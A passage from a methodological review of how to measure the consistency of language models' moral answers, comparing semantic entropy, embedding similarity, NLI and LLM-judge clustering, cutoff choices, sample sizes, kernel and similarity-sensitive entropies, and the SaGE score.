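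Grewal and colleagues therefore skip clustering and average the similarities over all pairs of answers:

U = 1 − average cosine similarity

They tested this score on three models and three sets of short factual questions, and it matched or beat semantic entropy in every combination. They also used each measure to sort answers into reliable and unreliable at its best cutoff. For Llama 3.1 8B on one question set, the embedding score accepted 78% of the correct answers and 26% of the wrong ones, while semantic entropy accepted 65% and 17%.

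This trade-off may be worthwhile when the aim is to avoid rejecting good factual answers. In a moral consistency test, however, ignoring small differences may mean missing a conflict. For example, "Get proof, then tell your friend" and "Tell your friend, then get proof" contain the same words but give different advice.

### Opposite verdicts can lie close together

Embeddings are risky for moral text mainly because they track the subject of a sentence more closely than its verdict. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the way embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, since opposites such as "tell" and "hide" often appear in similar contexts. In MPNet, a widely used model, "Global warming is real" had a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global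 warming is real". Any cutoff low enough to group the two sentences that agree would also group the two that conflict. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models failed a similar three-sentence test.

Frias measured the problem in a deployed program that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its original meaning. The program should raise an alarm when the cosine similarity between the two versions falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarms because every rewrite scored at least 0.83. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and scored 0.96.

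Averaging the similarities does not help in such a case. Suppose a model gives the "withhold" instruction three times and the "administer" instruction three times, always in the same words. Of the 15 pairs of answers, 6 have a similarity of 1 and 9 have a similarity of 0.96. The uncertainty score of Grewal and colleagues is then about 0.02, which suggests near-perfect consistency, even though the answers are split evenly on whether to give a patient a drug. The entropy over the two verdicts is 0.69.

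Weakened obligations were even harder for the program to detect than negations. On rewrites from a separate writing session, Frias found an AUROC of 0.44 for telling negations from faithful rewrites, but only 0.125 for changes from "must" to "should". The weakened instruction was usually scored as more similar to the original than a faithful rewrite was. A moral consistency test that uses such embeddings could easily miss a shift from a duty to a recommendation.

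Part of the cause is shared wording. To remove its effect, Frias also compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same proportion of words with the original. The two best of nine embedding setups separated the reversals from the paraphrases with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. Their vectors therefore do carry information about the verdict, though each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind. Free-form answers are not matched for wording, so in practice the effect of shared words would remain.

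An entailment classifier is not clearly safer. When Frias tried one on the same task, its AUROC was 0.83 on the first set of rewrites but 0.53, close to chance, on the separately written set.

Some researchers use embeddings to find topics instead of equivalent answers. *Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection* (Halperin, 2025) splits reworded prompts and their answers into sentences, embeds the sentences, and groups them into shared topics. The score measures how far the topics of the answers depart from those of the prompts. This suits Halperin's aim of detecting answers that stray from the question. But "honesty requires you to tell" and "honesty does not require you to tell" could fall under the same topic, so stable topics would be poor evidence of a stable verdict.

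### Training embeddings to separate verdicts

Further training can lower the similarity between opposite statements. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of 50,000 sentences. They then trained MPNet to place each sentence closer to versions such as "I will probably go to school" and further from versions such as "I will not go to school". After training, the similarity between the "real" and "hoax" sentences about global warming fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and the similarity between the two that agree rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

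The trained model also did better on a search test where pairs of queries and documents differ in negation. It ranked both documents correctly in 41% of cases, up from 8%, with 25% expected by chance. Its average on general language tests fell slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1, but its score on clustering tests fell further, from 43.7 to 36.9. The clustering loss may matter less here, because those tests mostly measure grouping by subject, and answers to one moral question already share a subject. A more relevant side effect is that the model is trained to treat a hedged sentence as a close match for a firm one. This is useful for grouping "you should tell" with "you should probably tell", but it makes changes in how firm the advice is harder to measure.

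Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, trained embedding models to retrieve arguments by stance. Each query combined a claim with an instruction to find arguments that support or attack it. Before training, 39.7% of the arguments that Qwen3-Embedding-8B retrieved were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Training on pairs of arguments with opposite stances cut this error to 2%. Adding a second model that processes the query and the argument together only reduced the untrained system's error to 38.5%, and it raised the trained system's error to 35.3%.

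The training also caused what Sparacino and colleagues call topical collapse, in which the model gives so much weight to stance that it retrieves arguments on the wrong topic. On one test set, the share of retrieved arguments with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. They then varied the training examples and added arguments that Gemini 3.5 Flash had rewritten to reverse the stance while keeping much of the wording. On another test set, these changes cut wrong-topic results from 11.7% to 7.8% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. But for BGE-Large, a much smaller model, they nearly doubled the stance error, to 23.2%.

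Topical collapse should be less of a problem when all the answers respond to one question. But the models learned to match an argument to an instruction, such as "find arguments attacking this claim", which is closer to sorting answers into fixed stances than to comparing two answers. The experiments therefore show that embeddings can represent stance much better than they usually do, but not how well the trained models would cluster moral answers.

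### Asking a language model to form the groups

An LLM judge lets a researcher state in ordinary words what counts as the same answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of uncertainty measures, calls judges more flexible than NLI-based methods.

One way to use an LLM judge is to give it the question and two possible answers and ask whether one entails the other. McCabe and colleagues reproduce the prompt that Farquhar and colleagues used for this. The judge replies with one of the three NLI labels, and clustering then works as it does with a classifier. Comparing all ten answers in both directions takes 90 requests, though greedy assignment often needs fewer. McCabe and colleagues used an NLI classifier for their main experiments because it agreed with the human annotator about as well as the LLM judge did and cost less.

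The alternative is to list all the answers in one prompt and ask the judge to divide them into groups. This takes a single request and produces a partition directly, which avoids non-transitive matches. But the judge's standard may depend on which other answers are in the list, a problem that does not arise when it sees one pair at a time. For example, it may group "tell" with "tell if you are certain" when the list also contains a flat refusal, but separate them when the list contains only those two kinds of answer.

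Researchers can unknowingly settle moral questions through the wording of the judge's prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a single prompt that tells the judge to group equivalent answers and ignore "any linguistic markers of uncertainty or hedging". In its example, "I guess Paris is the capital of France" belongs in the same group as a plain statement of that fact. For a factual question, this separates the answer from the confidence the model expresses in it. For moral advice, the same instruction could lead a judge to treat "only if you are certain" as hedging and ignore a condition that changes what the person should do.

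### A medical clustering prompt

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, used a one-prompt judge to study whether mentioning a patient's sexual orientation changes the accuracy and confidence of medical answers. In the open-ended part of the study, GPT-5-mini grouped the answers of three language models. Its instructions were to:

- group answers that express the same core clinical idea, such as the same diagnosis, drug or treatment plan, even if the level of detail or explanation differs;
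- separate answers that give different diagnoses, drugs or mechanisms, or "clearly incompatible plans";
- put every answer in exactly one cluster, without leaving any out or inventing new ones.

Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that one set of answers can have several valid groupings, depending on how abstractly one describes them. They argue that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping and "does not require a uniquely correct clustering". They checked the judge by inspecting 50 randomly chosen clusters to see whether the answers within each one meant the same thing. This check can catch answers that the judge wrongly merged but not answers it wrongly separated, because two clusters that should be one can each pass. Wrongly separating answers raises the entropy and makes a model look less consistent than it is.

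Their argument is fairly strong for their study. They compared answers to versions of the same questions, using the same judge and instructions, so a general tendency to split answers into too many clusters would partly cancel out. Medical exam questions also usually make clear what kind of answer to give, such as a diagnosis or a drug.

Moral answers can reasonably be grouped by recommendation or by reason, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A advises telling the friend in all six answers, but gives three different reasons, each twice. Model B always gives the friend's wellbeing as its reason, but recommends telling the friend in three answers and staying silent in the other three.

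| Grouping | Entropy of model A | Entropy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| By verdict | 0 | 0.69 |
| By reason | 1.10 | 0 |

Model A is perfectly consistent under one grouping and model B under the other. Neither grouping is uniquely correct, but researchers have to choose one and apply it throughout before they can say which model is more consistent.

The medical instructions, when applied to moral advice, do not specify whether a judge should treat "tell" and "tell only if you are certain" as the same plan at different levels of detail or as incompatible plans. If the judge switches between these readings from one question to the next, its inconsistency will affect the score of the model under test.

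### What a moral prompt must specify

A prompt for moral answers should state separately how to treat verdicts, conditions and reasons. One way is to ask the judge to group the answers by verdict, then divide those groups by conditions, and finally divide the results by reasons. The six answers about the cheating partner would give:

| Level | Instruction to the judge | Groups | Entropy | Increase |
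|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Group answers that recommend the same action, ignoring conditions and reasons | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 / 6 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Conditions | Within each verdict, separate answers that apply in different circumstances | 1, 2, 3 / 4, 5 / 6 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| Reasons | Within each of those groups, separate answers with different main reasons | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 | 1.79 | 0.78 |

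Each level only divides the groups above it, so the increases in entropy add up to the final value of 1.79. Differences in reasons account for 0.78 of this total and differences in the basic verdict for only 0.45, a breakdown that can't be recovered from the total alone.

The prompt also needs rules for less obvious cases, such as whether "you must tell" and "you may tell" express the same verdict, and whether "tell now" and "tell later" do. It should distinguish hedging ("perhaps you should tell") from a condition ("tell only if you are certain"). Answers that take no position, such as "it depends on your values", need their own group so that the judge does not put them with the verdict they most resemble.

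To test the judge, a researcher could have people label pairs of answers from the same cluster and from different clusters, which would reveal both wrong merges and wrong splits. The researcher could also adapt Frias's matched design by adding four kinds of pairs: answers that agree in similar words, agree in different words, conflict in similar words, and conflict in different words. A judge that relies on wording would do well on pairs that agree in similar words or conflict in different words, and fail on the other two kinds.

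## How the threshold and the number of answers change the score

Entailment classifiers and embedding models both return a number for each pair of answers, such as a probability or a cosine similarity. The researcher sets a threshold on that number to decide whether the two answers count as the same, and also chooses how many answers to collect. Either choice can change the consistency score even when the model under test stays the same.

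### Lowering the cutoff

Suppose an embedding model gives the six answers about the cheating partner the similarities below. These invented values are tidier than real ones. A real model might place answer 1 closer to answer 6 than to answer 2 because answers 1 and 6 share wording.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
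| 3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1 |

As the cutoff falls, the same six answers go from the highest possible entropy to the lowest:

| Cutoff | Groups | H | H / ln 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 | 1.79 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 1, 2, 3 / 4, 5 / 6 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
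| 0.65 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 / 6 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the answers makes no difference at these four cutoffs, because every pair within a group passes and every pair from different groups fails. At other cutoffs, the order can matter.

Lowering the cutoff can even raise the entropy under a procedure like Azizi's, which compares each answer only with the first member of each cluster. Take four answers P, Q, R and S, in that order. Q has a similarity of 0.75 to P and 0.85 to both R and S. R and S have a similarity of 0.60 to each other and 0.50 to P. With a cutoff of 0.80, P is in one cluster and Q, R and S are in another, which gives an entropy of 0.56. With a cutoff of 0.70, Q joins P's cluster, so R and S are compared with P instead of Q. They are not similar enough to P or to each other to share a cluster, and the entropy rises to 1.04.

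### How two models can swap places

Model A is the model that gave the six answers. Model B answers the same question six times, in one line each time. Three of its answers are slightly different wordings of "tell your friend", and three are slightly different wordings of "do not tell your friend". Any two of its answers have a similarity of 0.95 if they give the same verdict and 0.45 if they give opposite verdicts.

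| Cutoff | Entropy of model A | Entropy of model B | More consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.79 | 0.69 | B |
| 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.69 | B |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.69 | A |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | tie |

At a cutoff of 0.90, model B scores as more consistent only because its wording is more uniform. At 0.80, the groups match a careful reader's sorting by verdict and condition, yet model B still scores better, even though its answers are evenly split on whether to tell the friend. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so the measure treats "tell" and "tell only if you are certain" as just as different as "tell" and "do not tell". At 0.65, the answers are grouped only by verdict, and model A scores better because five of its six answers favour telling.

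### Cutoffs in published studies

Pishehvar and colleagues put two answers in one cluster if the entailment probability exceeds 0.5 in both directions, so the classifier must give entailment a higher probability than the other two labels combined. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, merge two answers if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions, without a fixed threshold.

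These two rules can treat the same pair of answers differently. Suppose a classifier compares "tell your friend" with "tell your friend if you are certain" and, in one direction, gives probabilities of 0.2 for entailment, 0.7 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction. The first rule separates the answers. The second merges them if entailment is also more probable than contradiction in the other direction, even though the most probable label was neutral. The second rule is therefore much more likely to merge answers that differ only in a condition or an added reason.

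Azizi used an embedding model based on MPNet with a cosine cutoff of 0.7. The method lets a researcher tune the cutoff on one set of questions and then fix it before testing on others. McCabe and colleagues tried four DBSCAN radii from 0.05 to 0.15. These are cosine distances, so they correspond to similarities from 0.95 down to 0.85.

A cutoff that works for one embedding model may fail for another, because models spread their similarities over different ranges. The same cutoff may also fail on different text. With the version of MPNet that Truong and colleagues tested, a cutoff of 0.7 would merge their two conflicting statements about global warming. Moral questions often require a model to tell such opposites apart, which Azizi's factual questions rarely do.

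Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this problem affects clustering in general. In their view, no one can tell from the answers alone which cutoff finds the true groups, and a score may look stable only because of a convenient setting. They also found that different scores identify different questions as the ones a model is most uncertain about. From a set of science questions, they listed the 10% on which Qwen2.5-32B had the highest semantic entropy and the 10% with the highest value of a graph-based score that uses no cutoff. The Jaccard overlap between the lists was 0.134. If each list held 100 questions, they would share about 24, compared with 10 by chance. The two scores also use different formulas and treat similarity differently, so the cutoff explains at most part of the difference between the lists. Still, a study that lists the moral questions on which a model's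 answers vary most could produce a very different list with another score.

### Checking the groups against a person's

In the comparison with human grouping described earlier, McCabe and colleagues had one person sort 100 answers from GPT-4o-mini to each question. They measured how closely each method matched this sorting in three ways:

- Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of answers on which the method and the person agree, whether they both put the two answers together or both keep them apart.
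- The Fowlkes–Mallows index looks only at pairs that at least one of them put together. It takes the share of the method's matches that the person also made and the share of the person's matches that the method also made, multiplies the two, and takes the square root.
- Normalised mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if knowing one does not help to predict the other.

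Suppose a person sorts the six answers in the running example by verdict and condition into the 3-2-1 grouping. The table compares this grouping with four possible results from a program to show how these measures differ.

| Program's grouping | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-2-1, same as the person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Six separate answers | 0.73 | 0 | 0.72 |
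| 5-1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| One group | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0 |

Pairwise agreement is higher for separating all six answers than for the 5-1 grouping, while the Fowlkes–Mallows index is much higher for the 5-1 grouping. The index also gives 0.52 to a program that puts every answer in one group and so detects no differences. This weakness is worse when most answers really do agree. If five of the six answers belonged together, the same program would score 0.82.

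McCabe and colleagues obtained these results on the questions whose answers had more than one meaning:

| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, LLM judge | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, NLI classifier | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
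| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The NLI classifier scores highest on pairwise agreement, DBSCAN with a radius of 0.075 on the Fowlkes–Mallows index, and the LLM judge on mutual information. The differences between these three methods are small compared with the effect of changing the radius. As the radius increases from 0.05 to 0.15, the Fowlkes–Mallows index falls only from 0.86 to 0.79, but mutual information falls from 0.71 to 0.27. This is probably because the larger radius merges answers with different meanings, which has little effect on the index. A moral consistency test depends on detecting such differences, so mutual information is more useful for showing when the radius is too large.

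HDBSCAN, a version of the algorithm that needs no fixed radius, did worse than DBSCAN at every radius except the largest, so removing the need to choose a radius did not solve the problem. The experiment is also a limited guide to moral answers, because only one person did the sorting and the answers were usually a word or a few words, with no conditions or reasons. A radius that works well for names of composers and programming languages may not suit paragraphs of advice.

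### What five answers can miss

Suppose that a model recommends telling the friend 80% of the time and staying silent 20% of the time, and that a researcher can sort its verdicts without error. The true entropy is 0.50. If the researcher collects five answers, the chance that all five give the same verdict is

0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 0.33

In about a third of such tests, the model therefore gets a perfect consistency score. With three answers, the chance rises to 52%. The average entropy is also too low:

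| Number of answers | Chance that all agree | Average entropy | Average entropy / ln n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.16 |

The unnormalised entropy rises towards its true value of 0.50 as the number of answers grows. The normalised entropy falls, because the divisor ln n keeps growing while the model still has only two verdicts. Pishehvar and colleagues normalise to make scores comparable across different numbers of answers, but for a model with a fixed set of verdicts, normalising makes them less comparable. A researcher who tested one model with 5 answers and an identical model with 20 would conclude that the second was more consistent.

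The problem is worst for claims about single questions. Over many questions, even five answers per question can distinguish this model from one that repeats its verdict 99% of the time, since the second model would get a perfect score on about 95% of questions and this one on about 33%. But a perfect score on any one question is only weak evidence of which model produced it.

McCabe and colleagues found the same downward bias in practice. They compared the discrete entropy of ten answers with the probability-weighted entropy of 100 answers, which they treated as the true value. The smaller samples missed some meanings. McCabe and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, its third a third as likely, and so on. With five meanings, the rarest should appear less than once in ten answers on average.

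Weighting by probability does not remove the problem. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) describe a model asked whose coronation a march was written for. Its five sampled answers account for 80% of the probability of everything it might say in one scenario, and 40% in another. Semantic entropy is identical in both cases because it rescales the probabilities of the sampled answers to sum to one. Their measure includes the missing probability and gives 1.83 bits in the first case and 2.20 in the second. They designed and tested it for short answers. Any particular paragraph of moral advice has a tiny probability, so nearly all of the probability would be missing for every question, leaving little to compare.

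### Correcting for unseen answers

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. A standard solution, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of species seen exactly once. Many such species suggest that others remain unseen. McCabe and colleagues apply this to semantic clusters, with f₁ as the number of clusters that contain a single answer and n as the number of answers:

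C = 1 − f₁ / n

C estimates how much of the model's range of answers the sample has covered. For the 3-2-1 grouping, one cluster has a single answer, so C = 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Dividing the three observed clusters by 0.83 gives an estimated total of 3.6. An entropy formula from ecology, the Chao–Shen estimator, then shrinks each observed share p by C and gives extra weight to clusters that a sample of this size could easily have missed:

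H = −Σ Cp log(Cp) / (1 − (1 − Cp)ⁿ)

This raises the entropy of the six answers from 1.01 to 1.26.

The Good–Turing estimate fails if every answer has its own cluster, because C is then 0. In that case, McCabe and colleagues use only the graph-based count of meanings from Lin and colleagues, explained below. Otherwise, they use the larger of the two estimates. With ten answers per question, this hybrid had a lower average squared error than the plain entropy and the Chao–Shen estimator in all 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. On biomedical questions, the error for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 1.68 to 0.80. The improvement was small where the error was already low. For Gemma 3 12B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the error fell from 0.09 to 0.06.

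The Chao–Shen correction also works on average for the model with the 80/20 split, but not for individual questions. With five answers, there are three possible outcomes:

| Verdicts in the sample | Chance | Plain entropy | Corrected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five the same | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Four and one | 42% | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Three and two | 26% | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The corrected entropy averages 0.51, almost exactly the true value, but no single test comes close to it. Five identical verdicts give no evidence of a different one, so the correction leaves the entropy at 0. With a 4-1 split, the single dissenting verdict suggests that others remain unseen, so the correction raises the entropy above 0.69, the maximum for two verdicts. McCabe and colleagues saw similar overshooting in three questions put to Gemma 3. Its 100 answers had only two meanings, one of them rare, and both happened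 to appear among the first ten. The correction therefore suits averages over many questions, but is less suitable if the researcher already knows that only two or three verdicts are possible.

McCabe and colleagues note that wrongly separating equivalent answers raises the estimated entropy, while a small sample lowers it. In a study with five answers and a strict cutoff, these errors could roughly cancel, and correcting only one of them would make the result less accurate.

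### Counting meanings with a graph

Several scores avoid the cutoff by using the similarities directly. Lin and colleagues treat the answers as points in a network, or graph, in which the strength of each link is the average entailment probability in the two directions. They then calculate

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)

W is the table of link strengths, D is the diagonal matrix of each answer's total link strength, I is the identity matrix, and the λ are the eigenvalues of L. If answers in the same group have links of 1 and answers in different groups have links of 0, each group contributes one eigenvalue of 0 and U equals the number of groups. With link strengths between 0 and 1, U becomes a continuous estimate of the number of meanings. For a 3-2 split with links of 1 within each group, U is 2 if the links between the groups are 0, 1.32 if they are 0.5, and 1.11 if they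 are 0.8.

For moral answers, the main drawback of U is that it hardly reflects how many answers fall into each group. With no similarity between the groups, a 5-1 split and a 3-3 split both score 2, although a single dissenting answer is a much milder inconsistency than an even division. Lin and colleagues also tested a simpler score, the average distance over all pairs of answers, which distinguishes the two splits. It gives 0.28 for the 5-1 split and 0.50 for the 3-3 split if each answer's zero distance to itself is included. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models through Semantic Graph Density* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extends this average by weighting each pair according to the probabilities of the answers. On CoQA with Llama 3.1 8B, this version's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 1.52% higher than that of the best alternative.

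Lin and colleagues tested their scores by letting a model decline to answer the questions on which it was most uncertain. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, accuracy averaged over all rates of declining was 85.0% with U, 79.2% with semantic entropy and 78.8% with counting clusters. For LLaMA 2, semantic entropy was slightly better than U, at 94.0% against 93.1%. Even with only three answers per question, accuracy was much higher than without declining. Three answers can therefore be enough to detect unreliable answers to factual questions, but they would miss the 80/20 model's less common verdict about half the time.

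The choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of score. Lin and colleagues compared word overlap, the probability of entailment, and the probability that two answers do not contradict each other. The non-contradiction measure assigned low uncertainty to a set of mostly useless answers about why a plague devastated Athens, such as "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle", because they did not contradict one another. On a moral question, this measure would usefully ignore differences in reasons between answers that recommend the same action. But it would also count an evasion such as "it depends on your values" as similar to both "tell" and "do not tell", because the evasion contradicts neither.

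### Kernel Language Entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, address the weakness that let model B beat model A at a cutoff of 0.80. They describe two models whose answers form three clusters with the same probabilities. One model's clusters have unrelated meanings, while the other's are close in meaning. Semantic entropy is the same for both, but their score is lower for the second model. The main version works as follows:

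1. Run an NLI classifier on every pair of answers in both directions. Give 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and add the two values.
2. Use these sums as link strengths W in a graph, and compute the heat kernel K = e^(−tL), where L = D − W. The kernel is a table of similarities that also reflects indirect links through other answers, and t controls how far similarity spreads.
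3. Rescale K so that its diagonal sums to 1, and compute the Shannon entropy of its eigenvalues, known as the von Neumann entropy.

Nikitin and colleagues prove that their approach includes semantic entropy as a special case, since for any clustering some kernel gives exactly the same value. In tests with 12 models and five question sets, their score usually detected wrong answers better than semantic entropy did. For Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, their score had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy did better for Falcon 40B Instruct on Natural Questions, with 0.78 compared with 0.76.

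Researchers no longer need a cutoff for the classifier's labels, but they do need a value for t. The table shows the score for just two answers:

| Relation between the answers | Link strength | Score at t = 0.3 | Score at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction in both directions | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Neutral in both directions | 1 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Entailment one way, neutral the other | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
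| Entailment in both directions | 2 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

The scores are in a sensible order at both settings. "Tell your friend" and "tell your friend, who has a right to know" fall in the third row, so the added reason counts as a small difference and the researcher does not have to choose between strict and relaxed entailment. But the size of the score depends heavily on t. At 0.3, the default McCabe and colleagues used, two answers with the same meaning score 0.54, not far below the 0.69 for opposite verdicts. The score also depends on the number of answers, and ten that all entail one another score 0.15 at the same setting. The score can therefore rank questions or models tested in the same way, but a single value is hard to interpret without t and the number of answers.

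One way to choose t is to test which value best detects wrong answers, but this requires an answer key. Nikitin and colleagues also propose a method that does not. They add links to an artificial graph step by step, plot how the score falls, and avoid values of t at which it drops to zero almost immediately. The two methods gave similar results on their factual questions. The second method could also be used for moral questions, but it only rules out values of t that make the score useless. It cannot determine how much a condition or a different reason should count.

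The kernel can also define relatedness broadly enough to include antonyms. That would be a serious fault in a moral test, since "tell" and "hide" would count as close. The main version avoids this by giving contradictions a weight of 0, provided the classifier recognises them.

### Entropy with partial similarity

Leinster and Cobbold solved a similar problem for ecologists in 2012. A forest with ten species of pine is less diverse than one with ten unrelated species, but ordinary entropy is the same for both if the species are equally common. In their framework, the counterpart of Shannon entropy is

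H = −Σ pᵢ ln (Zp)ᵢ

Z is a table of similarities from 0 to 1, and pᵢ is the share of species i or, in a consistency test, of answer group i. The term (Zp)ᵢ is the average similarity between group i and an answer drawn at random. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) calls this the "ordinariness" of a species. If different groups have no similarity, (Zp)ᵢ equals pᵢ and the formula becomes ordinary Shannon entropy.

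Suppose three answers say "tell" and two say "tell only if you are certain". If the two groups have a similarity of 0, the entropy is 0.67. If they have a similarity of 0.8, (Zp)ᵢ is 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.92 for the first group and 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.88 for the second, so

H = −0.6 ln 0.92 − 0.4 ln 0.88 = 0.10

The formula needs no cutoff, but its result depends on the similarity scale. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) stresses that the framework makes no assumption about how to measure similarity, which for species could be genetic or functional. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) gives one example of a measure, the share of evolutionary history that two species have in common. Moral answers have no such natural scale. A researcher must decide whether "tell" and "tell only if you are certain" have a similarity of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and that decision largely determines the score.

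Researchers still face this choice when the similarities are computed automatically. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives a standard formula for converting a distance d to a similarity, e^(−ud), where the researcher chooses the scaling factor u. If the two groups above are 0.2 apart, their entropy is 0.09 with u = 1 and 0.55 with u = 10.

Changing u can also reverse the ranking of two models. The table shows the formula's results for models A and B, with each answer as its own group and 1 minus the cosine similarity as the distance.

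| Scaling factor u | Entropy of model A | Entropy of model B | More consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.26 | A |
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.99 | B |

A large u makes small differences in wording count almost as much as opposite verdicts, much as a strict cutoff does. With a small u, an even split between opposite verdicts scores close to 0 if their embeddings are close together, as it does with averaged similarities.

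SaGE, the moral consistency score of Bonagiri and colleagues, also compares embeddings without a cutoff.

### What to report

A study that groups answers with a cutoff should plot each model's entropy over the full range of cutoffs instead of reporting it at only one. If one model's curve is below another's at every cutoff, their ranking does not depend on the cutoff. If the curves cross, as they do for models A and B, the study should state where they cross and explain which side of the crossing fits its definition of "the same answer". The same applies to t in Kernel Language Entropy and to the scaling factor in similarity-sensitive entropy.

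Pairs of moral answers that people have labelled "same" or "different" can justify a particular cutoff. The labelling instructions must specify what has to match, because the best cutoff depends on it. In the similarity table at the start of this section, any cutoff above 0.74 and up to 0.84 reproduces the grouping by verdict and condition. Grouping by verdict alone requires a cutoff above 0.60 and no higher than 0.68, so no single cutoff produces both groupings.

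The researcher should choose the cutoff on some of the labelled questions and measure its errors on the rest, since a cutoff usually makes fewer errors on the pairs used to choose it. The set should cover several moral topics and include the same four kinds of pairs used to test an LLM judge. The study should report separate error rates for wrong merges and wrong splits, and how often the labellers agreed, since a program can hardly be expected to match labels on which people differ.

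The study should state the number of answers per question, use the same number for every model, and publish the size of each group so that others can apply a correction or a different divisor. The right number of answers depends on how rare a verdict the researcher needs to detect. To have a 95% chance of seeing a verdict at least once, a researcher needs 14 answers if the model gives that verdict 20% of the time, and 59 if the model gives it 5% of the time. McCabe and colleagues found that 10 was the most common choice in the studies they considered.

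## SaGE: the pipeline and the formula

Semantic Graph Entropy (SaGE) is a moral consistency score that needs no cutoff. Bonagiri and colleagues designed it to compare the principles behind a model's answers instead of the answers themselves. SaGE does not sort anything into clusters, and its only workable form is close to an average similarity. The formula printed in the full paper cannot have produced the published scores.

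### From a question to a score

The pipeline has five steps:

1. Vicuna-13b, an open language model, writes five paraphrases of a moral question.
2. The model under test answers each paraphrase.
3. Vicuna reads each paraphrase with its answer and writes a rule of thumb, the moral principle behind the answer.
4. An embedding model turns each rule into a vector. The vectors are the points of a graph, and the links between them record how far apart they are.
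5. A graph entropy formula turns the graph into one number.

Bonagiri and colleagues applied this to 10,000 questions and 11 models. This required 550,000 answers and as many rules, which would have been impractical to write by hand.

The prompt for the first step instructs Vicuna to be concise and keep the meaning unchanged. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Bonagiri, 2025), a master's thesis that retells the work, treats "Should you tell your friend about their partner's infidelity?" and "Is it right to inform a friend that their romantic partner is cheating?" as identical in meaning. But the second question can also be read as asking whether telling is permissible. Under that reading, a model can consistently answer "no, you don't have to" to the first and "yes, that would be fine" to the second.

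The embedding model in the fourth step is a version of DeBERTa trained on NLI data, so it is related to the classifiers used for semantic entropy. But it processes each rule separately and returns a vector instead of a label, so no step in the pipeline checks whether two rules contradict each other.

### What a rule of thumb is

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) introduced rules of thumb to record everyday social norms. Each rule is a judgment about an action, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." Crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules for 104,000 short descriptions of situations, sometimes several for the same situation. For someone who punched a friend for stealing, they wrote that injuring people, stealing and betraying a friend are wrong, but that wanting revenge is acceptable.

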